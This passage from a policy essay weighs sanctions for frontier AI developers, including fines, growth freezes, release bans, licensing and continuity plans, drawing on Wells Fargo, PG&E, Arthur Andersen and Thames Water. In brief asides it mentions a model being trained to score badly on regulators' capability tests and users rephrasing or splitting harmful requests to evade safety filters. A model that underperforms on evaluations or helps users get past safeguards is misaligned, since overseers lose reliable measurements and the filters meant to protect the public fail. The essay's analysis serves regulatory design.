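California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, or SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature originally voted for maximums of $10 million and $30 million. Neither state requires a licence. The federal government has been trying since December 2025 to override state AI laws.

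On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary framework for sharing new models with government evaluators and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and it told officials who they were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

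The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that officials now decide what standards a model must meet, who can use it early and when the public can have it. The think tank is a political opponent of the administration, but it is right that OpenAI had good reason to agree after seeing what had just happened to Anthropic. The arrangement is hard to assess as an enforcement pyramid because the administration has declined to publish the framework that might show what lies between persuasion at the bottom and withdrawal near the top.

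Congress is considering three major proposals, which Transformer compared in December in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, would set no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
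- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

The SAFE AI draft does the most to add sanctions between a warning and revocation, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months. Mills describes another bill, from Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner, that would set penalties of up to $250,000 a day for each violation.

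### The largest fines compared with revenue

OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was about $13 billion, or roughly $1.5 million an hour. California's maximum penalty for one violation equals about 40 minutes of that revenue, and New York's maximum for a repeated violation equals about two hours. The daily penalty in the Schatz-Warner bill would equal ten minutes of revenue. The EU's maximum fine of 3 per cent of annual revenue would be $390 million, or 11 days of revenue.

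In the earlier invented example, a developer gained $2 billion by hiding failed safety tests. A fine of $390 million would not deter that breach even if the developer were certain to pay it. Alphabet, which owns Google, had revenue of about $400 billion in 2025, so the EU could fine it up to $12 billion. A fine of that size would deter the same breach if the chance of punishment were above 17 per cent.

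Prosecutors in California could multiply the penalty by finding many violations, but they would need 390 of them to match the EU's maximum fine for OpenAI. The EU's fine also lags behind a growing company's revenue, because the European Commission's *Article 101* bases it on the previous year's turnover. For a developer whose revenue doubles every year, the maximum is about 1.5 per cent of its revenue at the time it pays.

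Legislators could raise these limits, and probably should, but a larger fine would still not stop anything dangerous.

### Supervisors inside the company

After a breach, a regulator could place its own engineers at the developer and charge the developer for them. The engineers would see test results as they came in, sit in on release decisions and question staff. Users would hardly notice, apart from some slower releases, and the regulator could withdraw the team in a day.

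Supervision is useful mainly because it makes other sanctions more likely, though it does not stop any activity directly. In the invented example, the growth freeze deterred the breach only if the chance of punishment was above 13 per cent. If resident engineers raised that chance from 10 per cent to 30, the same freeze would deter the breach.

A developer could evade the engineers much as Massey Energy evaded mine inspectors, by holding the real discussions elsewhere. It could also overwhelm them with documents or offer them jobs. Rotating the team would help counter the job offers, and protected channels for whistleblowers would help counter concealment. The AI Office has already opened such a channel.

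### Penalties for executives

Fining executives, banning them from the industry or prosecuting them avoids Coffee's deterrence trap, because these sanctions don't depend on what the company can pay. They harm users only if the company has nobody else who can do the executive's job.

Managers at Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, set unrealistic sales targets that led staff to open as many as 3.5 million accounts that customers may not have authorised. In 2020 a federal bank regulator fined the former chief executive, John Stumpf, $17.5 million and banned him from banking for life. Carrie Tolstedt, who had run the branches, later paid a $17 million fine and pleaded guilty to obstructing a bank examination, for which a court gave her three years' probation. An executive at an AI developer who hid failed tests from a regulator would be doing something similar.

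These penalties came years after the misconduct, partly because proving what an executive knew takes time. Companies can weaken the threat by paying executives' fines and legal bills, or by having a junior manager sign the risky documents. A statute could forbid reimbursement and require a named senior executive to certify each set of safety results personally. Executives would then find it much harder to claim ignorance, though honest ones might become reluctant to sign anything uncertain. A prison sentence or a ruined reputation is much harder to undo than a ban, so the regulator should have to prove its case first.

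### The Federal Reserve's cap on Wells Fargo

In September 2016 regulators fined Wells Fargo $185 million, less than 1 per cent of its profit that year, over the unauthorised accounts. More abuses then came to light, including that the bank had charged car buyers for insurance they didn't need.

On 2 February 2018 the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, imposed a much more severe sanction by forbidding Wells Fargo to grow beyond its total assets at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion, until it improved its governance and risk management. Wells Fargo also agreed to replace four directors. It could still take deposits and make loans, so existing customers kept their accounts. The Federal Reserve measured the bank's assets as an average over two quarters, so a few busy days would not put it over the limit. Wells Fargo's shares fell 9 per cent on the next trading day.

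Wells Fargo expected the cap to cost it $300 million to $400 million in profit that year and planned for an independent review of its reforms by September, but the cap lasted more than seven years. The bank changed its chief executive, sold several businesses and turned away deposits from large companies to stay under the limit. Between the end of 2017 and the end of 2024, its competitor JPMorgan Chase grew from $2.5 trillion in assets to $4 trillion.

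The Federal Reserve relaxed the cap once, in April 2020, when small businesses needed emergency loans during the pandemic. It let Wells Fargo make these loans outside the limit, provided that the bank gave up the profits. The Federal Reserve lifted the cap on 3 June 2025, after concluding that the bank had met the conditions for lifting it.

The regulator was able to keep the cap on Wells Fargo for seven years, even though the government could not have closed the bank without a financial crisis. The cap's effect on the bank's conduct is less clear. In 2021 another regulator fined Wells Fargo $250 million, partly for being slow to compensate customers, and in 2022 the consumer finance regulator ordered it to pay $3.7 billion over mishandled loans and accounts. Some of that misconduct had continued under the cap. The bank did eventually reform, but new management and several other orders may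 also have contributed.

A similar freeze should hurt a frontier developer far more than a bank. JPMorgan's assets grew by about 7 per cent a year, so a bank growing at that rate would be only slightly smaller after a one-year freeze than it would otherwise have been. A developer that would have doubled its revenue in that year would end it with half the revenue it expected, and might have fallen behind its competitors.

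### Freezing customers or computing capacity

Regulators of frontier AI would have to decide what to freeze. Banks report their total assets every quarter under settled accounting rules, but developers have no equivalent figure. A limit on customer accounts would be easy to check, but existing customers could use the model more, and one account could belong to a company that resells access to thousands of others. A limit on computing capacity would restrict both kinds of growth, but developers keep finding ways to run models on fewer chips.

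The regulator could use both limits and count a reseller's customers as the developer's own. It would also need exceptions, because a hospital that opens a new ward needs more capacity. The pandemic loans suggest that the developer should be allowed to serve additional critical users, but not at a profit.

While it is in force, a freeze on new customers also stops dependence on the developer from growing, which the bank's cap did not need to do. By imposing the freeze early, the regulator can keep its more severe sanctions usable.

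The freeze mainly hurts the developer's owners and people who wanted to become customers. The regulator can lift it overnight, although the developer might then need months to buy and install the chips it had put off.

### Barring new releases

A ban on new models also leaves current users with what they have. Most customers had to keep using an older model for almost two weeks before they could get GPT-5.6, but this caused little disruption because no hospital had built its systems around the new model. Competitors gain from each week of delay, so a developer in a close race might fear a three-month ban more than a large fine.

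The hard part of banning new releases is defining one. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that companies already adjust their models almost weekly. A ban with no exception for updates would block security fixes, but an exception would let the developer release a much better model as an update. Computing power is an unreliable way to tell a minor update from a much better model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, cite OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model that beat many larger ones at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the threshold in a proposed California law.

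A better rule would forbid any update that raised a model's score on agreed capability tests by more than a set amount. The regulator would run the tests, because a developer could train its model to do badly on them. The order should also cover releases abroad and through partner companies. Above all, it should cover publication of the model's weights, the numbers anyone would need to run a copy, because publication is the only one of these evasions that a later order could not undo.

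A release ban does not stop a developer from using an unreleased model internally. It would not have prevented the summer's incidents, which happened during testing. To prevent such accidents, a regulator would have to restrict the tests, for example by ordering the developer to run them on computers with no route to the internet.

### Disabling a function or excluding a group of users

If the danger comes from one function, the regulator can order the developer to switch off that function. A model that has been breaking into computers could lose the ability to run programs on its own but still answer doctors' questions. The order affects only people who use the function, and the developer can restore it within hours.

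Some functions are much easier to separate than others. A developer can completely cut a model's connection to outside software, but it can't remove the model's knowledge of software vulnerabilities as cleanly, because the same knowledge helps programmers fix them. Filters for dangerous requests block some harmless ones and miss some harmful ones, as the classifier Anthropic added to Fable 5 did. Users can also rephrase a harmful request or split it into parts that look innocent.

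An order can instead exclude a group of users, such as anonymous accounts or customers in a particular industry. This works only if developers can already tell these groups apart, which Anthropic could not do in June. Even then, most excluded users will have done nothing wrong, and some may get around the order by borrowing an account or buying access from a reseller. Developers could prepare by sorting business accounts into a few categories, such as health care and finance, when customers sign up.

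Both orders suit a danger confined to one function or group, just as a mine inspector's order to close one tunnel suits a danger found only there. They are less useful as punishment, because the developer may earn very little from the function or group it loses.

### Taking away a liability shield

Ball proposes a voluntary scheme that would give regulators another sanction. Private bodies, authorised and overseen by government, would certify developers that meet a higher standard of care. In exchange, the law would protect those developers from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models.

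A developer that lost its certificate would lose this protection, but its models would keep running. Investors and insurers would probably react the same day. The regulator could restore the protection for future misuse as quickly as it removed it, though the developer would still have to defend any claims over misuse that occurred while it had no certificate.

How much losing the shield hurts a developer depends on the liability it would then face. The loss matters little if courts would rarely hold the developer responsible for what its customers do. If they often would, one catastrophe could bankrupt the company and interrupt the service anyway. The developer might also write contracts that make its customers pay for such claims, which would shift the penalty from its owners to customers such as hospitals. A statute should forbid those contract terms, at least for critical users, and require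 the developer to carry insurance.

The liability in the SAFE AI draft would instead cover unintended actions by the model itself. A legislature that created this liability could offer developers a shield against part of it, which would add a benefit that could be withdrawn as a sanction.

### PG&E and California's six steps

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) supplies about 16 million people in northern and central California. In November 2018 one of its power lines started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people. The company filed for bankruptcy two months later and eventually pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter.

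California could hardly stop PG&E from supplying electricity. In May 2020 the state's Public Utilities Commission approved the company's plan for leaving bankruptcy, but only with a new enforcement process attached:

1. PG&E reports more often and submits a plan to correct the problem.
2. The commission oversees its management and operations more closely.
3. An independent monitor examines the company.
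4. A chief restructuring officer joins the management to push through changes.
5. A receiver takes control.
6. The commission reviews PG&E's licence and may revoke it.

This is an enforcement pyramid for a company that people can't do without. Outsiders gain increasing control over the company from the second step to the fifth, while the electricity stays on. A 2020 state law provides for a non-profit successor, which makes the sixth step somewhat less far-fetched.

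The commission put PG&E on the first step on 15 April 2021. The company had ranked its power lines by fire risk, then done less than 5 per cent of its extra tree clearing on the 20 most dangerous ones. It had to submit a plan within 20 days and then report every 90 days. That July, another PG&E line started the Dixie Fire, which burned nearly a million acres. The commission kept PG&E on the first step until December 2022, then released it because it was satisfied that the company had carried out the plan.

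One use of the lowest step is not enough to judge the process. The commission used that step to address a specific failure before another disaster, which it had often failed to do in the past. But it did not move to a higher step after a very large fire, and nobody knows whether it would ever appoint a receiver. Criminal punishment had not reformed PG&E either. A federal judge counted at least 31 wildfires and 113 deaths during the company's five years on probation for an earlier gas explosion.

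An AI regulator could likewise appoint a receiver to replace a developer's managers before interrupting its service. This would be harder at a frontier developer because much of its value lies in a few hundred researchers, who could resign as soon as the receiver took over. The receiver might still keep existing models running without them, and hospitals need that more than they need a new model.

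### Why to combine sanctions

Research on corporate crime suggests that combining several of these options deters better than relying on one. In their 2016 review, Schell-Busey and colleagues combined the results of 58 studies and sorted them by whether the government had changed the law, punished offenders, used milder measures such as inspections and education, or done several of these together. Only the combinations had a clear and consistent deterrent effect on both companies and individuals. The effects of single measures were generally small or uncertain.

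The review is better evidence for combining sanctions than for any particular combination, because the combinations varied a good deal between studies. Agencies with the resources to use several measures may also get better results for other reasons, and none of the studies concerned a growth freeze on an AI company. But combining sanctions could plausibly work better because each addresses a different weakness, and a developer would have to get around all of them at once. Supervisors make concealment harder, personal penalties deter executives who would willingly spend the company's money on fines, and a freeze affects owners who could afford any fine.

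When a regulator moves up a step, it should normally keep the lower sanctions in place. Wells Fargo, for example, faced fines, new directors, supervision and an asset cap together.

### The argument over a licence

A regulator could impose nearly all of these sanctions without a licensing system, so a designer has to decide whether to put licence revocation at the top of the enforcement pyramid.

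ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, proposes a licensing system in *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*. The proposal starts from warnings by leading scientists and company heads that advanced AI could cause human extinction, and from the voluntary nature of the companies' commitments. The regulator would require separate licences for training models above a threshold of computing power, operating large data centres, and building applications on a licensed model. For serious breaches, it could revoke licences, delete AI systems and prosecute. A safety board could also order a model shut down.

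Deleting a model that hospitals use would fail the test for a worthwhile sanction in all but the most dangerous cases, and the regulator could not restore the model if it later found it had been wrong. The proposal also describes no fines or partial stops for lesser breaches, so its regulator might have the same problem as the Broadcasting Tribunal, with few options between a complaint and destroying the business. But licensing the training stage is a good idea, because users don't yet depend on the model at that point.

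Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, doubts that governments have this much leverage. Banks submit to supervision because they need a charter, deposit insurance and access to the central bank. A developer that disliked its regulator could move abroad or publish its model for anyone to use. Koonin also thinks that safety tests before release poorly suit a technology that has so many uses and changes so quickly, and that restraining Western companies would help countries with less accountability. He would instead require developers to document their capabilities, tests and incidents for a government body, which could demand changes.

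Koonin is right that no national licence can control AI development worldwide, but a government has more leverage than he allows over a developer that supplies its country's hospitals. A developer that moved its offices abroad would still want to sell to those hospitals, and would need permission to do so. If it published its best model, it would give away most of its business. The threat to leave is more serious for a small country, which a developer could abandon without losing much. Koonin's own scheme also needs a sanction that a developer can't ignore, in case it refuses to make the changes that his examiners demand.

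Ball objects to the regulator rather than the licence. He expects a central agency to adapt too slowly and prefers several private bodies that compete and try different methods. This may well produce better technical standards, but a developer can leave a voluntary scheme when the rules become inconvenient and lose at most its liability shield. Private certifiers could handle the lower steps of enforcement, while a public regulator would still be needed for developers that left. Ball's point that models are constantly updated is a good reason to license companies instead of approving each model separately. Ball and Ramakrishnan likewise favour rules that apply to the company.

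Licensing could also make dependence worse. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) supports licensing but warns that complicated requirements could entrench a few powerful companies. Users would then have fewer alternatives and need longer to switch, which would make the threat of revocation less credible. The requirements should therefore apply only to the largest developers and stay simple enough for a new competitor to meet.

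Smith also describes separate licences for computing hardware, training and deployment. Separating them answers much of the case against a licence at the top, because a regulator could revoke a developer's right to train new models and leave it free to supply its existing ones. Its owners would lose their future business, but a hospital would keep its service and have months or years to find another supplier before the old model became obsolete. The developer could try to train abroad or buy a finished model, so the licence to supply customers should exclude any model trained without permission.

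### A proposed sequence

The sanctions below are ordered roughly from least to most harmful to users, because that harm largely determines whether a regulator will use them. A developer might rank them differently, and fear a ban on releases more than the appointment of an administrator. The last two orders in the table are not part of this ranking because they depend on where the danger is rather than on how the developer has behaved.

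| Step | Sanction | What it stops | Who loses most | Time to reverse | Main way to evade it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dialogue, information requests and a warning | Nothing directly | Nobody | None needed | Vague or incomplete answers |
| 2 | Correction plan and resident supervisors | Easy concealment | The developer, which pays for them | A day | Keeping evidence elsewhere |
| 3 | Fines, daily while a breach continues, and penalties for executives | Nothing directly, except a banned executive's work | Owners and executives | Refund after an appeal; bans at once | Reimbursing executives or blaming juniors |
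| 4 | Loss of the liability shield | Protection from some lawsuits | Owners and insurers | At once, for future misuse | Making customers pay |
| 5 | Bar on new releases | The spread of new capabilities | The developer and waiting users | At once, but the lead may be gone | Disguising a new model as an update |
| 6 | Freeze on new customers and computing capacity | Growth, including growth in dependence | The developer and would-be customers | Days for customers, months for chips | Resellers and more efficient models |
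| 7 | Outside administrator | The managers' control | Managers and owners | Weeks or months | Resignations and obstruction |
| 8 | Loss of the training licence | New models | Owners and research staff | Months | Training abroad or buying a model |
| 9 | Loss of the licence to supply | The whole service | Users and owners | Months, if at all | Lobbying for an exemption |
| Any | Disabling one function | One dangerous use | People who rely on that function | Hours | Rephrased or divided requests |
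| Any | Excluding one group of users | Access by that group | The group, including innocent members | Hours, if accounts are already sorted | Borrowed accounts and resellers |

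## Keeping the service running when a developer is suspended or removed

A regulator can make revocation usable by arranging beforehand for someone else to run the service. The Reserve Bank of Australia could threaten the chairman of the Bank of Adelaide because it had the power to seize his bank and keep it open. A continuity arrangement is a plan or legal power that keeps a service running while its operator is restricted, replaced or wound down, so the regulator can penalise the company without harming its users.

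Banks and water companies have had arrangements for years to keep their services running if the provider is suspended or removed. Accounting firms had nothing similar in 2002, when a prosecution destroyed Arthur Andersen, one of the largest.

### Arthur Andersen

Arthur Andersen was one of the five firms that audited nearly all large American companies. In autumn 2001 its staff shredded documents about Enron, an energy company that was collapsing in an accounting scandal. The Justice Department indicted the whole firm in March 2002, and a jury convicted it of obstructing justice in June. The maximum fine was only $500,000, but a convicted firm could not audit public companies, and clients had been leaving since the indictment. Andersen, which had employed about 85,000 people worldwide, stopped auditing public companies at the end of August. In 2005, after the firm had collapsed, the Supreme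 Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the judge had misdirected the jury.

Andersen's clients fared fairly well. Securities regulators let companies that had lost their auditor temporarily file unaudited accounts, and the other four firms took on most of the clients, often along with the Andersen staff who knew them. Andersen's employees suffered more, though few had worked on Enron.

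Andersen's collapse also made it harder to punish the next auditor. When KPMG admitted in 2005 that it had helped clients evade tax, prosecutors agreed to drop the case if the firm paid $456 million and accepted a monitor. A conviction might have left large companies with only three auditors to choose from. The number of agreements like this rose from a handful a year to dozens by 2007. In 2013 the Attorney General, Eric Holder, told senators that some banks had grown so large that they were difficult to prosecute.

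Prosecutors may have drawn too broad a lesson from the Andersen case. The legal scholar Gabriel Markoff examined public companies convicted between 2001 and 2010 and found none that had failed because of the conviction. Andersen was unusual because a conviction automatically ended its right to do its main work. Revoking a frontier developer's licence would do the same, so Andersen is a better guide to revocation than to most prosecutions.

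### Credit Suisse and the plan that nobody used

American regulators closed the failing Silicon Valley Bank on a Friday in March 2023. By Monday they had moved its business to a bridge bank, a temporary bank that the government runs until it finds a buyer. They installed a new chief executive, and two weeks later a competitor agreed to buy most of the business. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, reviewed the case in a report. *2023 Bank Failures* (2023) found that the authorities had dealt with Silicon Valley Bank and two other American banks without bailing out shareholders. The authorities had little planning information to work from, and the report stresses that banks need plans ready for keeping key staff.

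The largest banks must have a resolution plan for how the authorities would restructure the bank while its essential services continue. Credit Suisse came closest to testing one. The bank still had plenty of capital, but its customers had lost confidence after years of scandals, and in October 2022 they withdrew as much as 15 billion Swiss francs a day. The Swiss regulator, FINMA, had begun preparing for a possible resolution in the summer of 2022. By Sunday 19 March 2023 it was ready to carry out the plan and reopen the bank on Monday. Instead, the Swiss authorities backed a takeover by UBS, the country's other big international bank.

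| | The plan FINMA had ready | The takeover by UBS |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | Lose everything | Receive UBS shares worth 3 billion francs |
| Bondholders | Lose about 16 billion francs on the riskiest bonds; holders of other bail-in bonds become the new owners | Lose the same 16 billion francs; the others keep their bonds |
| Managers | New ones take over | UBS takes over |
| Risk to the public | A guarantee on up to 100 billion francs of central-bank loans | The same, plus up to 9 billion francs of losses on Credit Suisse's assets |
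| Result | A separate bank, parts of which could be sold later | One large international Swiss bank |

The authorities thought the takeover would calm markets faster and was less likely to go wrong. FINMA (2024) maintains that the plan was workable but riskier. The Financial Stability Board also concluded that the plan was ready, though it had written the international standards behind the plan and so had a reason to defend them. *The need for reform after the demise of Credit Suisse* (2023), a Swiss government inquiry by the Expert Group on Banking Stability, left open whether the plan could have worked. It found that nobody had explained in detail why the authorities set the plan aside. It also noted that only FINMA could order the plan, but the central bank could in practice veto it by refusing to lend.

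An AI regulator should expect the same temptation. In a crisis, officials will favour whatever seems least likely to fail over the next few days, and a takeover by a competitor will often look safer than an untested administrator. But using a severe sanction once can remove the substitute needed to use it again. UBS's takeover of Credit Suisse left Switzerland without a large domestic buyer for UBS, and Andersen's collapse left fewer auditors to replace KPMG.

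Switzerland therefore needs a plan for UBS that would work in practice. CeFPro Connect's *UBS crisis plan under fire from Swiss regulator* (2026) reports that the bank's emergency plan, which is meant to keep its essential Swiss services running, meets the formal requirements but lacks practical implementation. FINMA, the regulator, had been supervising UBS closely, with more than a third of its 2025 bank inspections carried out there. It judged UBS's wider resolution plan workable but said the emergency plan "cannot currently be regarded as executable", according to Bloomberg's *UBS Making Progress on Wind-Down Plans, Swiss Watchdog Says*. A frontier developer could likewise file a continuity plan that satisfies every rule but would fail when needed.

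### Thames Water and special administration

Nobody can punish the owners of London's water company by shutting off the city's water. If a British water company becomes insolvent or fails in its basic duties, the government or the regulator, Ofwat, can ask the High Court to appoint a special administrator. The administrator keeps the water running, restructures the company and looks for a buyer, and the investors may lose their money. Special administration has also worked in energy. When Bulb, a supplier with about 1.5 million customers, entered it in November 2021, its customers kept their gas and electricity, and a competitor took over the business 13 months later.

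No water company has ever gone into special administration, not even Thames Water, which serves 16 million people and is notorious for pollution, leaks and debt. *Reject Thames Water investors* (2026), from the EFRA Committee, the members of parliament who oversee water policy, blames the law's vague rules on poor performance. An application based on performance alone would risk a legal battle, which leaves insolvency as the only credible trigger. A company can therefore serve its customers badly for years as long as its lenders keep funding it.

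Money is the other obstacle. In July 2026, Armstrong (2026) reported in *Burnham risks £2bn bill in Thames Water special administration* that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, was set to push Thames Water into special administration, which could cost taxpayers £2 billion. Mortimer (2026) reported in *Zack Polanski Attacks Labour’s Water Industry Links* that the government had shelved the idea by mid-November.

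Thames has instead recommended a rescue by London & Valley Water, a consortium of its senior creditors. The consortium would put in £3.5 billion of equity, write off £6.4 billion of debt and give the government a "golden share" with a veto over matters such as control of the company (Reuters, *Thames Water’s creditors offer $4.58 billion in equity in rescue bid*, 2026). Senior creditors have also agreed to extend debts due in 2027 to March 2028, and a court will consider the extension on 13 January (Wraight, *Thames Water signs support deal with creditors holding over £12bn*, 2026). On 2 December Ofwat had yet to decide on the rescue (Wraight, *Thames Water board recommends L&VW recapitalisation to Ofwat*, 2026).

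The creditors have also asked for relief from fines. Thames is likely to incur more than £900 million in penalties over five years, which leaves it less money for the repairs that would prevent further penalties. The EFRA Committee calls this a "doom loop" but opposes the relief because the public would see it as rewarding failure. An indispensable company can evidently bargain for lighter punishment even when the state has a legal way to replace its owners.

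Insolvency would be a very poor trigger for appointing an administrator to an AI developer, because a developer that hides failed safety tests may have plenty of money. The statute would instead have to list the breaches that allow a regulator to ask for an administrator. It should also require developers to pay into a fund in advance, so that ministers don't have to find the money at short notice.

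### Who could run a frontier model without its developer

An administrator who takes over a water company gets its pipes, pumping stations and staff, most of whom have no reason to leave. A frontier developer's researchers might resign, but the administrator could manage without them if the only task were to keep the existing model running.

Running an existing model requires its weights, the software that spreads it across thousands of chips, the chips, and engineers who fix outages and watch for misuse. Cloud companies already provide much of this. Amazon and Google sell access to Claude through their own data centres, and Microsoft does the same for OpenAI's models, so a court looking for an operator would probably start with them. All three have invested in developers whose models they sell, and they build competing models, so a court would have to forbid the operator from copying what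 it learned into its own products.

An outside operator would be weakest at security. The developer's own staff know how people have tried to get around the model's safeguards and how to update the filters. Without them, the model might keep answering questions for months while becoming steadily easier to misuse. The operator could reduce that risk by serving only critical users whose identity it knows. It could also offer bonuses to the few dozen or few hundred engineers who run the service, as banks' retention plans do for key staff. Regulators don't know how many of those engineers are essential, but they could find out by having an outside team run the model for a weekend while the developer's engineers watched without helping.

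The operator also needs a copy of the model that the developer can't withhold. Buyers of business software have long used escrow, in which a third party holds the supplier's source code and releases it if the supplier fails. An escrow agent could hold a model's weights, but the operator would also need the surrounding software, safety filters and setup instructions to run the service. The agent would have to build a working service from its copy after each major update and check that the answers matched those of the live model.

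Every extra copy is also a target for thieves, and nobody can recall a stolen model. The agent could encrypt the copy and divide the key among five institutions, so that any three together could unlock it. Encryption would protect the stored copy but not the one an operator would eventually run. Escrow is also less dependable outside the developer's home country. In June 2026 the United States used export controls to cut foreigners off from Fable 5, and it might use them to block the release of an American model's weights in London or Paris.

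### Returning to an older model

The easiest replacement for a suspended model is often its predecessor. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, its customers could go back to Opus 4.8 the same day. Developers tend to retire old models to free chips for new ones. A licence could therefore require them to keep the last approved model available for a year after replacing it, with enough capacity for critical users. Customers would need to test their work on both models, since instructions written for one may get worse results from another.

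Falling back on an older approved model fails if the breach concerns the company rather than one of its models. A developer that concealed test results this year may have done so last year too, and the regulator would have no reason to trust the older model's approval.

The older model may share the defect, because developers reuse data and training methods from one model to the next. Before ordering anyone to switch, the regulator should therefore run the older model through the same test that exposed the defect. Anthropic found, for example, that weaker models of its own could produce the demonstration that had alarmed officials about Fable.

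An older model that shares the defect may still be usable, because a trick that gets a working cyberattack out of a strong model may get only a textbook explanation out of a weak one. If the test shows that the older model can do much less harm than the suspended one, the regulator could allow it with the dangerous function switched off or for identified users only. If the harm is about the same, users need a model from another developer or a way of working without a model. Hospitals should therefore have a second fallback and check that it isn't built on the first, the way Cursor's Composer 2 was built on Kimi.

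### Moving users to a competitor

Changing suppliers is partly a technical problem. Many AI companies already accept requests in OpenAI's format, so a programmer can redirect software to another model by changing a few lines. But the new model may behave differently, so a hospital would still have to retest its software. Standards help more with stored data, such as past conversations, documents and records of what the model did. An AI licence could set terms similar to those in the EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025. The Act generally lets customers leave a cloud service with at most two months' notice and gives the provider 30 days to complete the move.

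Competitors also need spare chips to serve a suspended developer's users. Leaving thousands of chips idle would be very expensive, but a regulator could pay a competitor for the right to interrupt its less urgent work, such as a training run that can pause for a few weeks. Some factories get cheaper electricity on similar terms, by agreeing to shut down when supplies run short. The reserve need only cover users who can't wait, such as hospitals running triage systems, and they may be a small part of demand. The reserve would fail if the competitor rented its chips from the same data centres as the suspended developer and both lost them together.

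Notice gives users time to move but leaves the danger in place, as it did at the Pentagon. The regulator could reduce the danger sooner by ending access in stages. It might bar new customers on the first day, cut off ordinary users after three weeks, and allow hospitals and banks up to six months. If the defect helps criminals, most of the danger should disappear within those three weeks, because the remaining customers are unlikely to be criminals. If the model gives bad medical advice, hospitals should leave first. Users may also spend the notice period lobbying for an extension, so the order should require each critical user to report its progress in moving.

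These arrangements are of little use unless users have practised them. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act already requires banks and insurers to write and test plans for leaving the technology suppliers that support their critical functions. A hospital could do the same for AI by moving one department to its fallback for a day, then trying longer periods and more urgent work. The regulator should choose some of the dates, or staff will prepare specially for them. It should also record how long each switch takes, since a decision to revoke depends on that time.

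Drills also preserve people's ability to work without AI. Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 on four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI tool for spotting growths during colonoscopies. After the tool arrived, doctors working without it found precancerous growths in 22 per cent of colonoscopies, down from 28 per cent before. The researchers compared different patients before and after, so other changes could explain part of the fall. If the effect is real, staff may become less able to take over from AI each year unless they practise.

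### Treating firms in one industry differently

All these arrangements assume that a usable competitor exists. Ayres and Braithwaite offer a way to keep one in business, called partial-industry intervention. Governments usually regulate every firm in an industry or none, but they could instead regulate only the dominant firm, or support a small competitor without regulating the dominant firm. Either way, part of the market acts as a check on the rest.

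Their evidence for supporting a small competitor comes from private companies. Carmakers and defence ministries often pay to keep a second supplier of an important part, even when the first is cheaper, because having an alternative limits what the first can demand. In one American case, a buyer of shock absorbers for nuclear power plant pipes contracted to help a new manufacturer enter the market. The existing manufacturer immediately cut its price and tried to secure a long-term contract, which suggests it took the threat seriously.

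Thousands of separate hospitals are less likely than one large buyer to pay for a second AI supplier, because each would benefit from having one but would prefer the others to pay. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore suggest that a government should ask what one large buyer would do in its citizens' place. The government should not pay for a second supplier if such a buyer wouldn't. Even if the buyer would, the government must still consider the cost of running the scheme and the risk that companies will capture it.

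In the earlier invented example, losing a developer for 90 days cost users $18 billion. If a second supplier cut the switching time to 20 days, users would save $14 billion. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance each year that the service ends because of something like bankruptcy, a cyberattack or a foreign government's order. A single buyer would pay up to $280 million a year for the second supplier. A regulator could justify somewhat more because having a second supplier also makes the threat of revocation credible.

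A government could use that money to buy some of its own AI services from a smaller developer. The dominant developer would probably respond as the maker of shock absorbers did, by offering discounts to hospitals that agree to buy only from it. Requiring critical users to buy, say, a tenth of their AI services from another developer would prevent exclusive contracts and keep the second supplier familiar with those users' work.

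Another option is to run a tested open-weight model on publicly owned computers for hospitals and emergency services, since no developer could withdraw it. It would probably be less capable than the best closed models, but triaging patients or summarising records may not require that much capability. A government that shared the House chairmen's worries about Chinese models would have to pay for a model developed outside China.

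Ayres and Braithwaite argue that different rules for dominant and small competitors are justified, despite possible complaints of unfairness, because the firms affect the market differently. They worry more that officials might use such powers to burden one company for another's benefit, so they want open decisions, rights of appeal and public interest groups to take part.

Their argument is mainly about prices, and part of it doesn't apply to safety. An unregulated competitor helps customers by charging less, but it may be the next source of danger if it tests its models less, and a revocation would send it thousands of new users. Small developers could have less paperwork, but any that train models above the capability threshold should face the same safety tests.

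### When the substitute is worse

Even a tested substitute may be less safe than the model it replaces. If a developer loses its licence for concealing one serious flaw, its model might still be better protected against misuse than the substitute. The regulator should compare the two before it acts, and approve substitutes for each critical use in advance, when it has time to assess them properly.

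Paying for the capacity to serve existing models is safer than paying to train new ones. Open-weight models are a particular problem because anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards. Running a public copy of one that is already available adds little risk, but funding a stronger one permanently gives new capabilities to everyone, including criminals. Subsidizing closed competitors could also do harm by adding another company to the race for more capable models.

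These costs are a reason to limit continuity arrangements to critical users. Most people who use a chatbot to draft letters can switch to another one or write the letters themselves.

### A developer's threat to leave

Developers can also threaten to withdraw their own services. In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI might stop operating in the European Union if it could not comply with the planned AI Act. Two days later, after European officials criticised him, he said the company had no plans to leave.

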